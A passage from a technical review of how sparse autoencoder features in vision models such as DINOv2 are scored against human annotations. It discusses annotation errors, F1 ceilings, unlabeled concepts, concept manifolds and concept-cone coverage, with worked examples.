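The tests on masks and attributes treat human annotations as correct. But people often annotate quickly and from a fixed list of names, so the annotations contain errors. Some of these errors lower the score of a perfect feature, and others raise the score of a wrong one.

### How far annotators agree

A single expert annotator produced most of the masks in ADE20K, the dataset used to evaluate Spatial-SAE. *Semantic Understanding of Scenes through the ADE20K Dataset* (2016) reports that this annotator relabeled 61 of the images after six months, and that on average 82.4% of the pixels got the same label both times. The annotator labeled one region "snow" in one round and "ground" in the other.

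The 82.4% agreement between the two rounds gives a rough error rate. Suppose each round labels a pixel correctly with probability $p$, independently of the other round, and that two wrong labels rarely coincide. Then $p^2 \approx 0.824$ and $p \approx 0.91$, so about 9% of the pixel labels in one round are wrong. The true share could be higher, because the same person labelled both rounds and people tend to repeat their mistakes.

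Two people labelling the same image disagree more than one person labelling it twice. Two outside annotators labelled 20 of the ADE20K images. For the better of the two, 7.9% of the pixels differed from the expert's labels because the annotator drew outlines differently, 14.9% because the annotator named objects differently, and 35.8% because the annotator left objects out. *ATLANTIS* (2021), a collection of images of bodies of water, shows the same contrast. Three annotators relabelled 52 images, many chosen because they were hard. Their average IoU with the approved masks was 57% to 62% over all the images, but 73% to 76% on the images they had originally labelled themselves.

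Outlines are the most reliable part of human labels. For *EPIC-KITCHENS VISOR Benchmark* (2022), five people annotated the same 186 images from kitchen videos. On the 940 objects that all five marked, masks from different annotators had an average IoU of 90.3%. Only some of the five marked another 187 objects, which were 17% of all the marked objects. The same paper cites an agreement of about 80% for the outlines in COCO.

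A feature that traced COCO's objects as well as a second annotator would therefore have an IoU of about 0.80. Disagreement about outlines can account for little of the shortfall in the worst results in the literature, such as *CFM*'s consistency of only 13.1% on COCO-Stuff.

### The highest score a perfect feature can reach

CUB's attribute labels come from crowd workers, and the average attribute applies to about a tenth of the images. The following error rates are assumptions, chosen to show how the arithmetic works. Of 1,000 images, 100 have the attribute. The annotators miss a fifth of these, and wrongly mark 2% of the other 900. They therefore mark 80 images correctly and 18 wrongly. A perfect feature fires on all 100 images with the attribute, of which only 80 have the label, so

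$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times 80}{100 + 98} \approx 0.81 .$$

In general, if a share $\pi$ of the images has the attribute, annotators miss a share $m$ of those, and they wrongly mark a share $f$ of the rest, a perfect feature scores

$$F_1 = \frac{2\pi(1-m)}{\pi + \pi(1-m) + (1-\pi)f} .$$

With the same error rates, F1 is 0.88 for an attribute present in half the images but only 0.42 for one present in 1% of them, because the images wrongly marked as having the rare attribute outnumber those marked correctly. A benchmark that averages F1 over attributes, as MATCHScore does, gives a rare attribute as much weight as a common one.

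Even random label errors can reverse a ranking of SAEs, because they need not lower every score by the same proportion. Suppose that 10 of 1,000 images have an attribute. One feature fires on five of those images and no others, and another fires on all 10 and on 20 other images.

| | F1 with correct labels | F1 with noisy labels |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow feature | 0.67 | 0.24 |
| Broad feature | 0.50 | 0.29 |

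The noisy labels mark about 28 images, most of them wrongly. When scored against these labels, the narrow feature seems to miss nearly all of the marked images, while the broad feature's score drops less.

Agreement between annotators does not directly give the ceiling. In the first example, two independent annotators with the same error rates would mark about 64 of the same images, and the F1 between their labels would be 0.66. A perfect feature scores 0.81 because only the labels it is compared with contain errors. A feature is therefore not necessarily suspicious if it agrees with the labels better than a second annotator does.

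Systematic errors are more dangerous because they can give the wrong feature a higher score. Suppose 100 birds are mostly orange and 60 of them have orange upperparts, but annotators mark "orange upperparts" on all 100. A general feature for orange birds that fires on all 100 has an F1 of 1, while a feature that correctly fires on only the 60 has an F1 of 0.75.

### Concepts that nobody annotated

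A feature for something outside the list of labels either counts as a failure or does not count at all, depending on how the benchmark takes its average. MATCHScore and the plausibility score average over labels or classes, using the best feature for each, so the leftover features have no effect. An average over features, using the best label for each, is lowered by them. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 features match labels perfectly and that the other 900, which stand for things without labels, match at 0.1. If every label has a perfect feature, the average over labels is 1 and the average over features is 0.19.

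In *Archetypal SAE*, Fel and colleagues show several candidates for such features in DINOv2. One fires on the shadows of dogs, another on barbers but not their clients, and a third along the edges of petals. ImageNet has no labels for the shadows or the edges, and a label for the whole image can't distinguish the barber from the client.

The evidence for these readings is a set of example images with the active patches highlighted. The images fit the descriptions, but they fit others too. The first feature might respond to any dark patch on the ground beside an animal. The second might respond to whoever is standing, or to the person holding the scissors, and the third to any thin, curved boundary with strong contrast. Photographs of benches with shadows, of barbers without clients and of leaves would help to distinguish between these readings. Fel and colleagues suggest that the model may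 use the shadow feature to judge depth.

Later work supports part of the suggestion. *Into the Rabbit Hull* (Fel et al.) tested the features of a new DINOv2 dictionary that matter most for estimating depth, using images altered to remove or preserve particular cues. Local blurring, for instance, suppresses shadows. The features fell into three groups, one of which relied on shadows and soft gradients of light. DINOv2 therefore seems to have shadow features that help with depth. The experiment has no bearing on the barber, and it does not show that any of the shadow features is specific to dogs.

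The evidence for the "Elsewhere" features, which fire everywhere except on an object, is stronger because it includes an intervention. Fel and colleagues found that the rabbit feature stopped firing when they masked the rabbit, even though it had fired only on patches outside the rabbit. Masking the dog but not its shadow would test the shadow feature in the same way. Labels would give contradictory results for the rabbit feature, which matches the image label "rabbit" well but has no overlap with the rabbit's segmentation mask.

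Hundreds of features in the same dictionary fire only on register tokens, which are extra vectors that DINOv2 computes alongside the patches. These features respond to properties of the whole photograph, such as motion blur, lighting or the distortion of a wide-angle lens. Masks can't test them because register tokens have no position in the image. Testing them would require image-level labels for blur and lighting, which object datasets such as ADE20K and COCO aren't designed to supply.

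### Features finer or coarser than the label

A label vocabulary also fixes the level of detail at which features are scored. Suppose 100 images show dogs, and one feature fires on exactly the 20 that show spaniels. Its F1 for "dog" is 2 × 20/(20 + 100) ≈ 0.33. A feature that fires on all 400 animal images, including the 100 dogs, has an F1 of 0.40 for "dog". Both features are coherent, and both would score 1 if the labels included "spaniel" and "animal".

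Grouping several features under one label, as Klotz and colleagues do, helps when the features are narrower than the label, as with the spaniels, but adding features to a group can't stop a broader animal feature from firing on cats. A feature that is too general has to be compared with a group of labels instead, such as "dog or cat or horse". A taxonomy supplies such groups in advance. Each extra group makes a chance match more likely, so the untrained baseline must use the same groups.

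The level of detail in a label sometimes depends on the annotator rather than the concept. The ADE20K annotator who wrote "snow" once and "ground" once was correct both times. A snow feature would have scored well against the set of masks labeled with "snow" and badly against the set labeled with "ground".

### Three causes of a low score

SAE features describe a model's activations, not the image content that people label. If no feature matches the label "spotted breast", the vision model may not represent spots, the SAE may have missed them, or the labels may be poor. A linear probe on the raw activations distinguishes some of these cases. A fairly complete diagnosis also requires correcting the labels on a sample of test images.

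| Cause | Probe, original labels | Probe, corrected labels | Best feature, corrected labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model lacks the concept | Low | Low | Low |
| The SAE missed it | High | High | Low |
| The labels have random errors | Low | High | High |
| The labels have systematic errors | High | Lower | High |

With only the original labels, the first and third rows look alike, and so do the second and fourth. Random errors lower the probe's test score even if the probe has learned the concept, because they partly average out during training but remain in the test labels. The probe learns systematic errors, however. A probe trained on the faulty "orange upperparts" labels would detect orange birds and score highly, and the benchmark would penalize the SAE for a feature that fires correctly.

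Corrected labels don't remove every ambiguity. A probe for a rare attribute may have too few examples to learn from. A probe trained on CUB's attributes may also succeed by recognising the species, as Bader and colleagues found with the classifiers they tested. Detecting this requires edited images. Conversely, a probe may score low even though the model represents the concept, because no single flat boundary separates it from the rest.

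### Concepts with a shape

A concept manifold is a smooth curve or surface in activation space along which the value of a concept changes. The days of the week, for example, lie roughly on a circle in the activations of some language models, with Wednesday next to Thursday. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* generalises the linear representation hypothesis by writing an activation as a sum of points on a few such shapes,

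$$x = \sum_{i \in S} f_i(m_i),$$

where $S$ contains the concepts present, $m_i$ is the value of concept $i$, and $f_i$ places that value in activation space. If every shape is a ray from the origin, this is the ordinary hypothesis.

An SAE can represent a shape in more than one way. In capture, a small fixed group of atoms spans the space containing the whole shape, and the same features fire at every point on it, in different proportions. In shattering, each feature covers its own stretch of the shape. In dilution, which lies between the two, many redundant features overlap.

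Comparing these solutions with human labels gives very different results. Suppose that a vision model stores the orientation of cars as a circle, and that an SAE shatters it into twelve features, each covering 30 degrees. If cars face all directions equally often, each feature is active for one car in twelve and has an F1 of only 0.15 for "car". For the label "facing left", defined as a 90-degree range that contains exactly three of the features, each of the three scores 0.50. Combining them with "or" raises the score to 1. If the SAE instead captures the circle, no feature stands for a particular direction, and one would have to read the angle from the strengths of several features at once. Yes-or-no labels don't suit this case, so a better test would label each car with its angle and measure how well the group of features predicts it.

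In SAEs of five types trained on the language model Llama 3.1 8B, the usual outcome was dilution, meaning that rebuilding a shape took many more features than the dimensions it occupied. For calendar years, many SAEs had some features that fired for years with the same last digit and others that fired for years in the same decade. A person looking at only one of these features might well call it polysemantic.

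Features that belong to the same shape are hard to find by comparing their atoms, because neighbouring stretches of a curve can have quite different directions. The study instead records whether each feature is on ($s_i = 1$) or off ($s_i = -1$) and fits a pairwise model,

$$p(s) \propto \exp\Big(\sum_{i<j} J_{ij}\,s_i s_j + \sum_i h_i s_i\Big).$$

The terms $h_i$ account for how often each feature fires. A positive coupling $J_{ij}$ means that two features tend to fire together, as in capture, and a negative one means that they tend to exclude each other, as in shattering. The couplings clearly grouped nine features by the three known shapes they came from (colours, days and temperatures). A simpler measure of how often one feature fires when another does also recovered the groups clearly, but cosines between atoms did not. This evidence comes from synthetic data and a language model, so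 we don't yet know how often vision SAEs break up orientation or lighting in this way.

### Regions instead of directions in DINOv2

For DINOv2, Fel and colleagues propose a related picture, the Minkowski Representation Hypothesis. Each activation is a sum of a few weighted averages. A patch might be mostly "rabbit" among the animals, mostly "brown" among the colours and mostly "fluffy" among the textures. If $a_j$ are the landmarks, or archetypes, and $T_i$ is the $i$-th group of them, then

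$$x = \sum_{i \in S}\ \sum_{j \in T_i} z_{ij}\,a_j, \qquad z_{ij} \ge 0, \qquad \sum_{j \in T_i} z_{ij} = 1 .$$

The idea follows from how attention works. Each head outputs a weighted average of vectors, with weights that sum to one, and the layer adds up these outputs. On this view, a concept is a region around a landmark. An activation can become more brown, for example, only until it reaches the landmark for brown, whereas an ordinary SAE feature can grow without limit.

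Fel and colleagues call their evidence preliminary, and it has weaknesses. They found that a straight line between two patch vectors soon leaves the data, while a path through neighbouring vectors stays close. But that path runs from one data point to the next, which nearly guarantees that it stays close. Their hypothesis also places the vectors in a sum of convex regions, which is itself convex, so straight lines between its points should stay inside. The straight-line result fits the hypothesis only if different patches draw on different groups, or if the data fill the region thinly. Fel and colleagues also rebuilt each image's vectors from only ten archetypes, with less error than their SAE. But the archetypes were specific to each image, while the SAE has to use the same atoms for all images.

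If the hypothesis is right, activations from one layer aren't enough to identify the concepts. A regular hexagon, for instance, is both the sum of three line segments in different directions and the sum of two triangles pointing opposite ways, so someone who sees only the hexagon can't tell which shapes produced it. Human labels could show which description is easier to name, but not which one the model computed. To find that out, Fel and colleagues suggest looking at the attention weights and earlier layers.

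### Comparing discovered concepts with supervised ones

*A Geometric Unification of Concept Learning with Concept Cones* examines whether the directions a concept bottleneck model learns from labels lie in the SAE's cone, the set of all vectors its atoms can form with non-negative weights.

For each labelled direction $v_i$, the method finds non-negative weights $\alpha_i$ that minimise $\lVert v_i - \alpha_i^\top D\rVert^2 + \lambda\lVert\alpha_i\rVert_1$, where the rows of $D$ are the atoms and the second term favours using few of them. Coverage is the share of squared length recovered:

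$$\text{Coverage} = \frac{\sum_i \lVert \alpha_i^\top D\rVert^2}{\sum_i \lVert v_i\rVert^2}.$$

Suppose the labelled direction is (0.6, 0.8) and the atoms are (1, 0) and (0, 1). The closer atom has a cosine of 0.8 with the labelled direction, but the two atoms together rebuild it exactly with weights of 0.6 and 0.8. With $\lambda = 0.2$, the penalty shrinks the weights to 0.5 and 0.7, and coverage is 0.74.

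Three further measures accompany coverage. The alignment score matches each SAE feature to the labelled concept it correlates with most strongly, once by direction and once by activations, and averages the two results. $R^2$ measures how well a linear map predicts the bottleneck model's activations from the SAE's. F1 compares the 20 most active concepts on each image with the concepts matched to the 20 most active SAE features. The table gives the results for TopK SAEs, with the trained SAE's score before the slash and an untrained SAE's score after it.

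| | Coverage | $R^2$ | F1 | Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT, CUB | 0.20 / 0.75 | 0.81 / 0.71 | 0.13 / 0.07 | 0.092 / 0.092 |
| ViT, ImageNet | 0.01 / 0.91 | 0.76 / 0.20 | 0.17 / 0.05 | 0.34 / 0.13 |
| DINOv2, CUB | 0.14 / 0.74 | 0.86 / 0.77 | 0.12 / 0.09 | 0.13 / 0.10 |
| DINOv2, ImageNet | 0.01 / 0.87 | 0.77 / 0.27 | 0.15 / 0.05 | 0.35 / 0.16 |

The untrained SAE has higher coverage every time because random atoms form a wide cone. The paper acknowledges this and recommends reading the measures together, but it also counts high coverage in favour of ReLU and JumpReLU SAEs. On CUB with DINOv2, both have a coverage of 0.75, almost the same as the untrained SAE's 0.74, so their high coverage is not evidence of learning. Their $R^2$ of 0.94 is better evidence. The other measures clearly separate trained from untrained SAEs on ImageNet but much less so on CUB, where alignment with ViT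 shows no difference.

Under the paper's sensible principle, a good SAE should contain the labelled concepts and may contain others. The alignment score doesn't follow this principle, because it averages over the SAE's features and every feature without a labelled counterpart lowers the average. The score did decline as dictionaries grew.

The reference directions also have errors, because they come from a trained model that inherits the mistakes in its labels and may add others. If a bottleneck model recognises "yellow crown" by the species that usually have one, an SAE with a clean feature for yellow crowns will match the model's direction less closely than an SAE with features for those species.

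### The case for labels

Human labels can be wrong in many ways, but errors in scores that don't use labels are harder to see. For example, a reference encoder gives no reason for rating two photographs as similar. Chiaburu and colleagues found that scores without labels mostly did not agree with one another, and concluded that evaluation should be based on a known ground truth.

Once labels exist, they can also be reused to evaluate many SAEs. Klotz and colleagues use them as a substitute for human judgement, which avoids a new user study each time. The same labels give the same score in every laboratory, so two groups that disagree about an SAE can find the images responsible. *A Geometric Unification of Concept Learning with Concept Cones* gives another reason to use labels, which is specific to vision. A person has to link visual features to words, whereas the features of a language model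 can often be linked to words directly.

People can check the labels, concentrating on images where the feature and the label disagree. In the example with the F1 of 0.81, the perfect feature and the labels disagree on 38 of the 1,000 images. The feature fires on 20 images that lack the label and doesn't fire on 18 that have it. An annotator could check all 38 in a few minutes and would find the feature right every time. The annotator should not know which images the feature fired on, and the set should also include images where the feature and the label agree, because both can make the same mistake.
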